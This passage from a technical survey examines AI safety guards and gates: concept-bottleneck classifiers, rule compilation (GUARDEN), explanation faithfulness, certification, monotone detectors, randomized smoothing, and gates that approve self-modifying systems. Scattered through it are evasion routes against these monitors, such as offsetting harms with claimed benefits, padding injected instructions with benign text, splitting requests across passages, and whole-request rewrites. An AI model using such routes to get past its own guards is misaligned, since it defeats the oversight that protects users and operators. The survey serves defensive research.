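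This correction applies to a single prompt. The encoder has not changed, so the next question about the same game will probably get the same inflated intent score. Changing a weight affects all traffic, including prompts whose intent score was correct. Lasting improvement requires new training examples for the concept that failed, and developers can at least identify that concept from a record of reviewers' corrections. A gate that must decide within milliseconds cannot wait for a reviewer, so corrections are mainly useful for appeals and for cases the gate has passed to a human.

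The list of concepts also limits what the gate can detect. If a new kind of harm involves none of the three concepts, all three scores stay low and the gate will miss it whatever weights it uses. An ordinary linear head might still detect something unusual in the representation. Developers can add an unnamed "other" signal to recover some of that ability, but this again lets the decision depend on information outside the named concepts.

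*ConceptGuard* (2025) obtains concepts without labelling examples for each one in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. The researchers identified features related to jailbreaks and wrote logical rules that block a prompt when those features appear. They report better detection than safety-trained baselines with few false alarms, but call the work a proof of concept. All the features came from the language model's first block, where the network has done little to combine words into a larger meaning. People also named the features after training, based on their own interpretation, so a feature named "roleplay" may respond to other things too.

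### Adding up named harms

SafetyAnalyst, a moderation system from 2024, scores a request by the consequences of answering it. A language model lists the harms and benefits that a compliant answer could cause and estimates features of each, such as likelihood and severity. An additive formula with readable weights then combines these estimates into a harmfulness score. An operator who considers privacy violations especially serious can increase their weight, and a reviewer can remove a harm that makes no sense.

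A sum makes trade-offs explicit, but it also allows trade-offs an operator might not want. Suppose the sum adds each harm's likelihood multiplied by its severity, and subtracts benefits calculated in the same way. A 10% chance of a harm with a severity of 100 adds 10 points, which five benefits worth 2 points each would cancel. An attacker could exploit this by claiming that a dangerous request serves medical research, teaching and public safety. An operator can prevent this with a fixed rule that blocks any request with a sufficiently severe harm, whatever the benefits.

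The sum also depends on which consequences the language model lists. If the model omits the most serious consequence of a request, that consequence adds nothing to the sum, however high its weight. A reviewer can notice the omission by reading the list, which wouldn't be possible with only a single score.

### How information leaks through concept scores

A concept score may reflect more than the concept it is named after. Concept scores are decimal numbers, and a network can encode other information in small differences between them. This is called leakage.

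Suppose developers train an encoder and a head together, with the single concept "mentions a weapon". The encoder could learn to give weapons in video games a score of 0.95 and real weapons a score of 0.99. A reviewer would read both as "yes". The head could then learn

logit = 100 × weapon − 97

The game prompt has a logit of −2 and a harm score of 0.12, while the real one has a logit of 2 and a harm score of 0.88. The verdicts may be right, but they depend on a distinction that isn't in the list of concepts.

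Leakage also makes corrections misleading. Suppose a reviewer confirms that the game prompt mentions a weapon and sets that concept's score to exactly 1. The logit then rises to 3 and the harm score from 0.12 to 0.95, even though the reviewer only confirmed what the encoder had predicted.

Training the concept predictors and the decision head together encourages leakage, because extra information in the concept scores helps the network predict the final label. Developers can reduce leakage by training the concept predictors only on concept labels and fitting the head afterwards. Training then no longer rewards the predictors for leakage, but a head fitted to the decimal scores can still exploit differences that happen to predict harm. R²-Guard's classifiers existed before its rules, so they could not have learned to encode extra information for it, but leakage is still possible because it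 uses their full decimal scores.

Rounding every concept to yes or no before the head uses it blocks this route almost entirely. GLiGuard's rules work this way, since they receive labels rather than probabilities. However, the head can then no longer distinguish a doubtful concept from a certain one. In the weapon example, both prompts would count as "yes" and receive the same verdict, so the developer would have to add "takes place in a game" as a concept to separate them. The list of concepts would be longer, but it would include the real reason for the verdict.

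### Safety rules compiled into logic

Companies and regulators often have written rules, with conditions and exceptions that a list of harm categories does not capture. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARDEN, which turns such rules into small programs that check images.

Before the gate receives any images, a language model compiles the rule by splitting it into parts joined by AND, OR or NOT. It keeps splitting those parts until each is a simple statement about an object's state or the relation between two objects. A second model scores each split and suggests improvements. A rule that food must not stand near cleaning products would be split into statements such as "there is food", "there is a bottle of cleaner" and "the food is near the bottle".

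To check an image, GUARDEN lists the objects and relations that the statements require. Separate tools then find the objects, read any text and estimate distances. Fixed geometric rules decide whether one object is near, inside or on top of another. If the detector is less than 80% confident about an object, a vision-language model suggests another search term. The program then evaluates the AND, OR and NOT steps to reach a verdict. A reviewer can read the whole program and see which statements the tools judged true or false.

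Kim and colleagues built a benchmark with 24,000 images that break a rule and 10,000 similar ones that do not. They compared GUARDEN with a vision-language model, Gemma 4 26B, that received the full text of the rules, and with five more elaborate methods using the same model. The scores are F1 in percent:

| Rules | Model given the rule text | Best other method | GUARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food safety code | 45.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
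| New York building code | 78.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Meta's community standards | 26.6 | 59.5 | 69.0 |
| UK advertising code | 57.1 | 57.4 | 74.9 |

GUARDEN's lead in food safety is smaller than the variation between its own runs, but its gains on the last two sets of rules are substantial. In an ablation, the compiled program stayed the same, but the vision-language model judged each statement directly from the image instead of using the visual tools. Average F1 was 68.6, compared with 51.9 for the model given the rule text and 78.7 for the full system. The logic therefore accounts for roughly 17 points of the improvement and the visual tools for another 10.

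The quality of the compiled program is just as important. Without the second model's feedback, average F1 fell to 57.1, which removed most of the advantage over giving the model the rule text. A badly compiled rule is as readable as a good one, so a person who knows the regulation should check each program before the operator uses it.

GUARDEN also reduced false alarms. Kim and colleagues paired images with rules from Meta's standards that did not apply to them. The model given the rule text reported a violation in 12.1% of these pairs, and GUARDEN did so in 2.0%. For the rule on dangerous organisations, the rate fell from 52.8% to 7.8%. Long rules full of alarming words seem to push a model towards finding violations more than a question about one object does.

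The benchmark probably favours this design. Image generators produced the pictures from inspection records and other descriptions of violations. For three of the four sets of rules, the researchers made the harmless images by altering violating ones, for example by deleting a forbidden object or changing its position. GUARDEN's statements describe exactly these kinds of difference. Real inspection photographs may differ in less orderly ways.

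### Editing a compiled rule

A change in UK advertising rules illustrates how an operator can update such a gate. Before October 2022, a gambling advertisement broke the code if it appealed more to children than to adults. GUARDEN compiled this into

violation = character OR text OR whole advertisement appeals more to children

The revised code prohibits any strong appeal to minors, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit it. The new program is

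violation = (character OR text OR whole advertisement appeals strongly to minors) AND NOT (advertiser has taken steps)

The verdict on a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot changed from "allowed" to "violation", in line with the official rulings. This change required no new examples or retraining.

This is a single case, and the edit changed both the logic and the question at each endpoint. The result therefore depends on whether a vision-language model can recognise strong appeal to minors. Geometry does not help with that, and the steps an advertiser has taken may not be visible in the image. A neural network still has to make the difficult judgements that the readable structure isolates.

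Kim and colleagues name two further limits. GUARDEN can only apply the rules it has, while human inspectors also reason from precedent. Published logic also helps attackers look for gaps, as well as helping regulators close them. The researchers estimate that GUARDEN would take 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image even if many of the steps ran in parallel. That is acceptable for reviewing advertisements but too slow for most chat messages.

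### Written explanations

Other guards provide a written explanation instead of a readable formula. According to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), reviewers and auditors may need the reason for a block to check it against company policy or the law. A written reason is easier to understand than a table of weights, but it may not have affected the decision.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which is based on an earlier guard called ARBITER. Before it decides, ARBITER writes out the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. This takes more than nine seconds per prompt. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 learned tokens, processes them in a single pass, and returns a verdict in 0.07 seconds.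 Its F1 score on the WildGuardMix test set is 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ARBITER.

After LR-Guard gives its verdict, a separate component can generate an explanation from the stored internal states if a reviewer asks for one. The explanation never affects the verdict. Islam and colleagues trained this component to reproduce what ARBITER wrote about the same prompts, so its output is closer to a prediction of ARBITER's reasoning than to a record of how LR-Guard reached its verdict.

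One annotator compared the explanations with the verdicts for 100 prompts. The explanation's conclusion matched the verdict in 85 cases. In the other 15, a reviewer would have read an argument that did not support the gate's verdict. The explanation preserved all three parts of ARBITER's reasoning in 72 cases. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an explanation can reach the same conclusion as the gate for unrelated reasons.

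Islam and colleagues tested whether the internal states affect the decision by replacing one prompt's states with another's. States from a prompt with the same label raised the average confidence in the correct verdict, while states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The states therefore influence the decision, but the experiment did not test whether the written explanation describes that influence correctly.

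ARBITER's explanations are more plausibly the reasons for its verdicts, because it writes them first and processes them in reaching each verdict. But a model can still decide on other grounds, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect the actual decision process.

These designs differ in how editing the explanation affects the verdict. If a reviewer changes a concept score in a bottleneck model or a statement in GUARDEN, the formula determines exactly how the verdict changes, if at all. Editing ARBITER's text before the verdict may or may not change the verdict, and editing LR-Guard's text does not change it.

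LR-Guard also lists the words that made a prompt unsafe, which a reviewer can test more easily than a written explanation. The reviewer can delete those words, run the guard again and check whether the score falls. If the score stays high, something else in the prompt was enough to cause the block.

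## What can be proved about a decision head

A gate that has stopped a million attacks may still miss the next one. A certificate can rule this out within a defined region of inputs by proving that a stated property holds at every point. The region might be every version of a prompt with up to two replaced words, and the property might be that the score stays above the threshold. Adversarial training gives no such proof. Certification requires a method that can check the whole region without trying every point. The method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a region that contains a failure. Many sound methods are incomplete, so they sometimes cannot certify a region that contains no failure.

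### Why large transformers are hard to certify

An exact solver has to consider two cases for each ReLU that outputs zero for some inputs in a region and a positive number for others. Fifty such ReLUs can produce 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Transformers also contain multiplications and other operations that do not split into a finite number of linear cases.

Bound propagation is much faster. It calculates a range for each number in the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the final range stays on the right side of the threshold. The ranges are often too wide because the method doesn't fully account for how the numbers depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, a calculation that treats the two terms as unrelated gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors build up over the layers, so the final range includes scores the network could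 never produce.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reduced this error for the products that attention layers compute. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. An earlier method replaced the product qk with a simple upper bound, here q. At q = 1 and k = 0.2, the bound is 1, but the product is 0.2. k is also an upper bound, and it is exact at this point but too high where k is large and q is small. The new method uses the mixture (1 − α)q + αk and searches for the values of α that give the tightest final result.

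With six-layer transformers, this method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. The models classified the sentiment of reviews and had at most six layers, while a guard based on Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Each test also changed only one word, and the certificate covered all vectors within a certain distance of that word's vector, so it covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector is that close. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) targets models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are still far smaller than many guards, and it also has to approximate some operations.

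### The lowest score in a box

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid these difficulties by leaving out the encoder. They define the region in the space of representations and certify only the linear head and its sigmoid. The simplest region is a box, in which each coordinate x_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. The lowest logit in the box is

z_min = Σ_i min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i) + b

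Each coordinate contributes its own term to the logit, so one can find the lowest logit in the box by minimising each term separately. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the coordinate's lower limit, and a term with a negative weight at the upper limit. The sigmoid is increasing, so the lowest logit gives the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the gate blocks every point in the box. Otherwise the gate lets through at least one point in the box. The calculation is exact, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

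Suppose a head has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. In a box where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.8, the lowest logit is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3. This gives a score of 0.43, so some inputs in the box fall below a threshold of 0.5. If the upper limit of x₂ is only 0.3, the lowest logit is 0.2 and the lowest score is 0.55, which certifies the box. The head is the same in both cases, but the smaller box leaves out every harmful input with x₂ above 0.3, so the certificate does not apply to those inputs.

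### Holes in three classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic examples. They first rotated the axes to fit the data more tightly, which leaves the scores unchanged if one rotates the weights too. They also tried grouping similar examples and drawing a separate box around each group. They tested each arrangement at two thresholds, one that balanced misses against false alarms and one set at the lowest score of any harmful example in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

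Every arrangement of boxes contained a hole in all three classifiers, at both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee over the region of harm. The single boxes were bound to contain holes, because each one enclosed all 10,000 toxic examples, some of which scored far below the threshold. The minimum scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. These misses are real, but running the classifiers on the examples would have found them without any proof.

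The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The grouping method can leave out examples that belong to no dense group, so the low-scoring examples may lie outside all of these boxes. The hole may then be a corner that corresponds to no possible text. Kezins and colleagues say they cannot check this because they cannot turn a point in this space back into a prompt.

The logit at such a corner can be far from the logit at the centre, because small shifts in many coordinates add up, as they do in an attack on a linear classifier. If each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama's representation can move 0.1 either way from the centre and every weight has a magnitude of 0.05, the logit at the worst corner is 20.5 below the logit at the centre. At a random point in the box, the logit would typically differ from the centre's by only about 0.18. A classifier could therefore score every real harmful text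 correctly and still misclassify the corner.

A box can also contain harmless text. Kezins and colleagues used precision to measure how well a box kept harmless examples out, and GPT-2's single box scored only 56%, so a low score inside it could be correct. Llama's single box captured only 23% of the harmful examples held out for testing, and drawing several boxes raised this to at most 28%. Even if Llama's box had passed, the certificate would not have covered most new toxic text, let alone kinds of harm absent from the examples.

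### Replacing the box with a probability

The researchers also described the harmful representations with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions. Unlike a box, this gives extreme corners very little weight. A linear head turns a normal distribution of representations, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, into a normal distribution of logits with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The share of the distribution that scores above the threshold t is

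coverage = 1 − Φ((ln(t / (1 − t)) − m) / s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the logits have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the coverage at a threshold of 0.5 is 93%. For a mixture, one averages the coverage of its components by weight. The results were:

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Harmful test examples caught | Gaussian coverage | Lower threshold | Gaussian coverage |
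|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% | 0.15 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 55% | 0.13 | 100% |

These figures, which Kezins and colleagues call probabilistic certificates, are guarantees about the fitted distribution, not about prompts. BERT's coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0.13, even though one of the toxic examples used to fit the distribution scored 0.070. Llama caught all 100 harmful test examples, but its coverage is only 80%. The researchers had to ignore correlations between coordinates for Llama, because 10,000 examples are too few to estimate them all. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples each classifier caught would have measured its catch rate more directly, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

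The lower thresholds would also be impractical. They made BERT flag 59 of the 100 harmless test examples and GPT-2 flag 83.

### Heads whose score can only rise

Developers can give the head a property that holds everywhere, instead of drawing a region around known examples. One such property is monotonicity, which means that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x_i ≤ x′_i for every i. A linear head is monotone if none of its weights is negative. For any monotone head, linear or not, the lowest score in a box is at the corner where every input is at its lower limit.

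Monotone heads are most useful when an attacker can easily add things but not remove them. Malware authors can pad a program with harmless code, but removing the malicious code would defeat their purpose. If each input to a monotone head can only rise when something is added, padding cannot lower the head's score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that monotone inputs and a monotone classifier are together enough for robustness. It also proves a converse, that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed inputs.

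Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used this idea to detect Windows malware. They kept eight of 13 feature categories, those in which an attacker could not easily make a program look less suspicious. For example, an attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but cannot easily obtain one, so a missing signature can safely count as suspicious. They dropped the network addresses a program contacts, because an attacker can replace those at will.

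The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The researchers call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It includes the effects of both the dropped features and the monotone constraint.

They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. One combination caught 73% of malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56% of malware, and an attacker could not hide that share with any of the easy changes the researchers had considered, but this guarantee did not cover the other 17%.

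Monotonicity did not protect against distribution shift. A monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware from just after that date but only 44% from June 2014. Its false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

### Proving several properties at once

Attackers can easily remove material as well as add it. For example, a spammer can shorten a profile or send fewer tweets. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) enforced five properties that hold for all possible inputs. One was monotonicity, based partly on what attackers have to pay. Followers are expensive to buy, so having more of them must not raise an account's spam score. Another property ensured that changing any one feature that is cheap to alter could not reverse the verdict on an account with a spam score of at least 0.98.

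Their classifier adds up the scores of many small rules. After each round of training, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property. In one illustration, the detector looked for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. The solver found that a page running three background processes could score lower than an otherwise identical page running one. The training program then adjusted the rules to remove that violation, and the cycle repeated until the solver proved that none remained. This is practical because the classifier consists of a few small trees with 7 to 25 inputs. Training a spam-account detector took a median of 29 hours, compared with a minute for an ordinary one.

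The ordinary detector caught 87.0% of spam accounts, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Enforcing all five properties reduced the catch rate to 81.6% and left the false-alarm rate almost unchanged at 2.4%. When the researchers enforced only monotonicity, using XGBoost, a standard program for building tree ensembles, the catch rate was much closer to the ordinary detector's, at 86.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A linear classifier restricted to non-negative weights is also monotone but caught only 70.1%, so the catch rate depends heavily on the kind of monotone head.

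Chen and colleagues constrained only 6 of the 15 features to be monotone, whereas Incer and colleagues constrained all of theirs. This probably helps explain why the loss was so much smaller for Chen and colleagues, but it also made their guarantee narrower.

### A monotone head needs a suitable encoder

The malware and spam detectors above use features that people designed. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, combined a monotone head with a neural encoder in a detector called MalSets. It examines the permissions, function calls and other text strings in an Android app. A text-embedding model and a small network turn each string into a vector. MalSets then takes the highest value of each coordinate across all the vectors and passes the result to a linear head with positive weights.

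For example, suppose the highest values for a malicious app are 0.9 on one coordinate and 0.3 on another. The attacker adds a harmless-looking string with values of 0.1 and 0.8, which raises the second maximum to 0.8. No added string can lower either maximum. The logit would fall from 2.1 to 1.1 with weights of 3 and −2, but rise from 3.0 to 3.5 with weights of 3 and 1.

Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on 30 months of later apps. They then simulated attacks that added pieces of harmless apps to malware. The table shows the F1 score without attacks and the success rate of the strongest attack, which had full knowledge of the detector:

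| Detector | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that the attack disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, an older neural detector | 37.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with a non-negative output layer | 17.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights throughout | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets design with an ordinary head | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

The second row is the most important for structured decision heads. Making only the output layer monotone lowered F1 by 20 points and gave no protection, because added strings could still lower the numbers that the layer received. MalSets succeeds because, in the step before the head, added strings can only raise those numbers.

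The guarantee lowered MalSets' F1 score by about 10 points, since harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. Under sustained attack, however, MalSets scored higher than the version with an ordinary head. When attackers disguised all malware and the disguised apps also entered the monthly updates, the ordinary version had an F1 score of 30.3% or 36.7%, depending on how far the attackers went, while MalSets scored 38.4% in both cases. The guarantee does not apply to malware that MalSets already misses, to attacks that remove malicious features, or to attackers who corrupt the training data.

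### From added code to added text

Monotone scoring also suits records that grow over time. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes it for logs of a program's activity, so that new lines can never lower the probability of malware. A gate could then stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold, because later activity could not bring the score back down.

This rule suits language less well, because later words can make an alarming phrase harmless. If each added word could only raise the score, a gate that blocked "How do I kill" would also have to block "How do I kill a process in Linux?"

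A head that is monotone in named risk scores avoids this problem. The encoder can use the whole sentence to give it a low violence score, while the head guarantees that a higher violence score never makes the text look safer. But an attacker can also use context to lower the risk scores. In Biswas's tests, ordinary text around an injected instruction reduced the attack score from ProtectAI-v2, and a monotone head would pass that reduction on.

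A gate could get the same guarantee as MalSets by running the encoder on each passage separately and using the highest score. Adding whole passages could then never hide a harmful one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also takes a maximum over short windows, but it lacks this guarantee because the hidden states in a window depend on the text before it. However, separate scoring would miss requests that an attacker scatters over several passages, a method that worked against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

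### Certifying a vote over altered copies

Randomized smoothing can certify the whole classifier, including its encoder, without analysing its internals. The gate makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each, and takes a majority vote. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) describes masking some words and replacing them with similar ones.

A simpler version that only masks words shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose every copy keeps k of the n words, chosen at random, and hides the others. If an attacker has replaced d words, a copy that hides all of them is the same as a copy of the original text, so the classifier gives it the same verdict. The share of such copies is

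C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The attacker can change the verdict only on the remaining copies.

If a prompt has 100 words and each copy keeps 10 of them, replacing five words in the prompt leaves 58.4% of the copies unaffected. The attack can therefore lower the share of "harmful" votes by at most 41.6 percentage points. If 95% of the copies of the original prompt are classified as harmful, at least 53.4% still will be after the attack, and the gate blocks the prompt. With six replaced words, the guaranteed share falls below half, to 47.2%, so the certificate no longer holds.

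The classifier has to recognise harm from a tenth of the words, and keeping more quickly removes the guarantee. If each copy kept 50 words out of 100, replacing one word would affect half the copies, and no vote could certify the verdict. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which another model repairs each damaged copy before the classifier receives it.

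The gate also has to estimate the vote from a sample. In the example, the true share of "harmful" votes must exceed 91.6%. If 950 of 1,000 copies receive that verdict, one can be more than 99.9% confident that the true share is above this threshold, but 95 of 100 would not be enough. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certificates usually need tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. Even a guard as fast as GLiGuard would need 43 minutes to classify 100,000 copies of a short text one after another. Processing them in parallel would be faster but would not reduce the computation.

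The number of changed words is also a poor way to define the certified region, because it doesn't reliably show whether a prompt is still harmful. If a gate is certified to block "How do I build a bomb at home?" after any one-word change, it must also block "How do I build a shed at home?" Certifying only synonym substitutions avoids this, but neither kind of certificate covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request, as PAIR and TAP do.

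### Constraints on the output

A developer can also guarantee that a network's outputs satisfy a rule by adding a final layer that corrects every output. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that penalizing violations during training is not enough, because the network may still violate the rule in use.

Suppose a guard's network returns a violence score v of 0.8 and an overall harm score h of 0.3, but a rule requires h to be at least v. A common correction, called projection, moves the output to the nearest point that satisfies the rule, which is 0.55 for both scores. Raising h to 0.8 would also satisfy it. At a threshold of 0.6, the gate would let the text through after projection but block it after the other correction, so the rule alone does not determine whether the gate makes the right decision.

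Recent methods handle more complicated constraints than this:

- *Pinet* (2025) projects outputs onto any convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.
- Constante, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, mix the output of an accurate network with that of a second network that always satisfies the constraints.
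- Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, add a trainable layer for linear constraints that may depend on the input, and prove that the outputs satisfy them for all inputs.
- *HardNet++* handles nonlinear constraints by repeated small corrections. Under certain mathematical conditions, these can bring the remaining violation below any chosen limit.

*Casper* (2026) addresses logical rules over categories, such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". R²-Guard only gives more weight to combinations of categories that satisfy such a rule, whereas *Casper* aims to exclude combinations that violate it completely.

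These layers guarantee that the outputs are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct. If the guard misses an attack and scores it 0.01 for both violence and overall harm, the output still satisfies the rule.

A constraint can give a stronger guarantee when it applies directly to an action. Suppose an agent may pay at most $100 without approval. If the software enforces this limit on the amount it actually sends, no prompt can make the agent exceed it in a single payment, even if the classifier misjudges the request. This guarantee is possible because the amount is a number that the software can check. The software has no such number for whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, so a classifier still has to make that judgement.

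## The argument that learned gates fail over unlimited use

A certificate for a single decision does not limit how many mistakes a gate makes over its lifetime. The total matters most when the gate approves changes to an AI system, such as new weights or code, because an unsafe change affects everything the system does afterwards. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) argues that a learned classifier cannot do this job indefinitely, but that a verifier can if it accepts only changes inside a region proved safe. Scrivens sets out the theory in a companion preprint.

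### Two demands on the gate

At each step n, the system proposes a change to itself. Let δ_n be the gate's miss rate at that step, the share of unsafe changes it would accept, and let a_n be the share of safe changes it would accept. Scrivens asks for both

Σ δ_n < ∞ and Σ a_n = ∞

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, even if the run never ends. The second means the system can keep improving without limit. A constant miss rate, however small, fails the first condition because the expected number of unsafe acceptances grows without bound. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, and it will also reject more safe changes.

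Suppose the gate gives each change a safety score. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. The best possible rule accepts every change above a cut-off, which gives

a_n = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ_n) + 1)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If the allowed miss rate at step n is 1/n², the results are:

| Step | Allowed miss rate | Cut-off | Safe changes accepted |
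|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.33 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal were safe, this gate would accept only about five in an endless run, with more than half of those five accepted in the first ten steps.

### The exact conditions

The theorem covers schedules in which δ_n is at most c/n^p, for some constant c and some p above 1. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a score is among safe changes as among unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then gives

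a_n ≤ C × δ_n^(1 − 1/α), where C = (E[L^α])^(1/α)

Here E is the average over unsafe changes, and α can be any number above 1 for which that average is finite. In the example with normal scores, α = 3 gives a_n ≤ 2.72 × n^(−4/3). The sum of these upper bounds is finite, so no classifier that uses these scores can meet both demands on this schedule.

The proof needs E[L^α] to be finite for some α above p/(p − 1), which is 2 when p = 2. Overlap between the two groups' scores does not guarantee this. Suppose the best classifier accepts a share δ^0.1 of safe changes when its miss rate is δ. Every score can come from either group, but E[L^α] is infinite once α exceeds about 1.1. On the 1/n² schedule, this classifier accepts 25% of safe changes at step 1,000, and the total number it accepts grows without limit.

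The result also depends on how quickly the allowed miss rate falls. If scores are normally distributed and the allowed miss rate at step n is 1/(n × (ln n)²) from step 2 onwards, total risk is finite but the number of safe changes accepted grows without limit. The growth is very slow, with about seven acceptances between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 if every proposal is safe. The companion preprint acknowledges that the impossibility does not hold for some slowly falling schedules. Scrivens nevertheless writes in the introduction to the experiments that no classifier can meet both demands when the distributions overlap, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves.

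Summing the δ_n also assumes that every proposal is unsafe. The expected number of unsafe acceptances is the sum of r_n × δ_n, where r_n is the probability that the proposal at step n is unsafe. If training made unsafe proposals rare quickly enough, this sum could stay finite even with a fixed threshold.

### Collecting more evidence for each change

The theorem assumes that the gate's information about each change does not keep improving. If the operator can instead run k independent tests on each change and average the scores, the two groups are √k standard deviations apart. To keep accepting half of all safe changes on the 1/n² schedule, the gate needs 6 tests at step 10, 14 at step 100, 23 at step 1,000 and 50 at step 1,000,000. This gate is still a classifier, but it meets both demands. Making the tests independent is difficult, since rerunning the same network on the same change adds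 no information.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, study a gate of this kind, although it tests whether a change improves performance, not whether it is safe. The gate compares each proposed system with the current one on freshly drawn test cases. Each attempt gets a share of a fixed error budget, and the gate accepts the change only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of a wrong acceptance within that share. They prove that the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays within the total budget.

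Wu and colleagues also prove a limit that resembles Scrivens's theorem. If no set of test results is ever more than C times as likely under the actual change as under one that brings no improvement, the expected number of acceptances is at most C times the budget, however a finite budget is divided. Slow schedules help with normally distributed scores only because the likelihood ratio for such scores has no upper limit. But they stress that a system with lifetime error control can keep improving, because collecting more evidence for each change can remove the limit on acceptances.

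When the amount of evidence is fixed, the decline can begin early. Wu and colleagues calculated how often the best possible test would accept a small real improvement, given at most 512 observations and a total error budget of 5%. The rate fell from 62% on the first attempt to 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. They trace this effect to earlier research on approving updates to medical software.

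Their experiments show that a strict gate can still allow progress over a limited run. In one numerical task with 40 rounds, a gate that used only a brief screening test accepted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The stricter gate accepted none in 2,000 runs and ended with slightly better performance, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations.

Other gates for self-modifying agents have avoided errors mainly by accepting very few changes. In *PACE* (2026), statistical gates accepted fewer than one change per run on average, while a gate that accepted every apparent improvement let through 13 to 21. An audit judged 72% to 100% of those to be false improvements. The statistical gates prevented damage, but the agent's accuracy stayed at its starting level. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also gives each successive edit a smaller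 share of an error budget and rejects doubtful edits. It tries to correct for how an accepted edit changes the conditions under which the gate judges later ones, but Wu and colleagues note that the safety of the combined system remains unproved.

### A verifier based on distance

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version of the system that has passed a full safety check. In the simplest experiment, the system is a neural controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle in the test scenarios. Let L now stand for a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the robot's path can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Any change smaller than

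r = m / L

then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the radius r is 0.0073. The gate accepts a change if its length is below r, which takes 0.01 milliseconds to check, compared with 410 for a full safety check. When the controller reaches the edge of this region, the operator runs the full check again and defines a new region around the current version.

The verifier also accepts some changes and rejects others, so the theorem would apply to it if the theorem's conditions held. They do not hold, because the region contains safe changes and no unsafe ones. For the same reason, the theorem would not apply to a classifier that learned to measure the same distance. It matters whether the gate's inputs contain a region free of unsafe changes and whether anyone can prove it, not whether the gate is called a classifier or a verifier.

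### What the GPT-2 result is conditional on

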